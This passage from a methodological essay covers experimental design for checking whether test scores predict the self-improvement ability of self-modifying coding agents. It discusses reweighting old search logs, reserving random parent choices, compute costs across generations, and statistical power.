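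Using old logs takes even less computation. *Open-Endedness Bench* scored 119 runs that other benchmarks had already recorded, without running any agents. But the log of a search such as DGM contains only the children that the search produced, and usually only their scores on the test that guided it. If the programs' code is available, the breeder can run them on an independent criterion. For 40 programs and 60 tasks, that takes 2,400 task runs.

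If the selection rule was random and its probabilities are known, the breeder can correct for how the parents in a log were chosen by weighting each child in inverse proportion to its parent's chance of selection. Under DGM's rule, the first child of an agent that solves 20% of the tasks would count about eleven times as much as the first child of one that solves 50%. The estimate then depends heavily on a few children of weak parents.

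A new search can avoid this by picking some parents at random. If one in five of 80 attempts starts from a random parent, each search adds 16 fair observations with little extra effort. This slows progress only to the extent that the usual rule was better than chance. Random choice also breaks the link between a parent's score and when the search picks it.

However, each of these observations is a single child whose score depends heavily on luck. Under the assumptions of the table above, detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 744 observations, or 47 searches. That is too many for one experiment, but several laboratories could reach that number together if they all reserved some random choices and published the results.

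### Later generations and stronger programs

So far, the protocol measures only one generation. To continue, the breeder can pick one child of each parent at random and let it write five children. Each further generation then takes another 25,500 runs, so ten generations take 255,000. If every child wrote five children, the second generation alone would take 127,500.

*Agent Plasticity* (2026) tracks improvement over repeated rounds in a cheaper setting. Agents played chess, Go, Hex and NetHack. Their language models stayed fixed, and they could carry only their written notes from one round to the next. Held-out evaluation measured how well an agent played separately from how efficiently it improved. Leading models improved at very different rates. A breeder could use such games for a pilot study, though learning to play Go is very different from designing a program.

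Picking the next parent at random is unlike a real search, which would use the test to pick it. But if the breeder uses the test in the experiment, each test produces its own lines of descent, and the tests can no longer share children. The design that best imitates a real search therefore also takes the most computation.

Experiments can't run for enough generations to settle what happens in the long run. In the earlier example with two lines of descent, the slow starter took the lead only in the sixth generation, so an experiment that ended after five would have ranked it last. A score that doesn't correlate with the ability to self-improve can also start to do so as gains accumulate, so a test that fails over one generation may still be useful over twenty.

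The result may also not hold for stronger programs. A breeder could check this by comparing the weaker and stronger halves of the 85 parents, but with only about 42 parents in each half, even a fall in the correlation from 0.5 to 0 would probably go undetected. The sample also doesn't include the programs that the breeder hopes to produce, so once the search yields programs that score above the sample's range, the breeder has to draw new parents and measure again.
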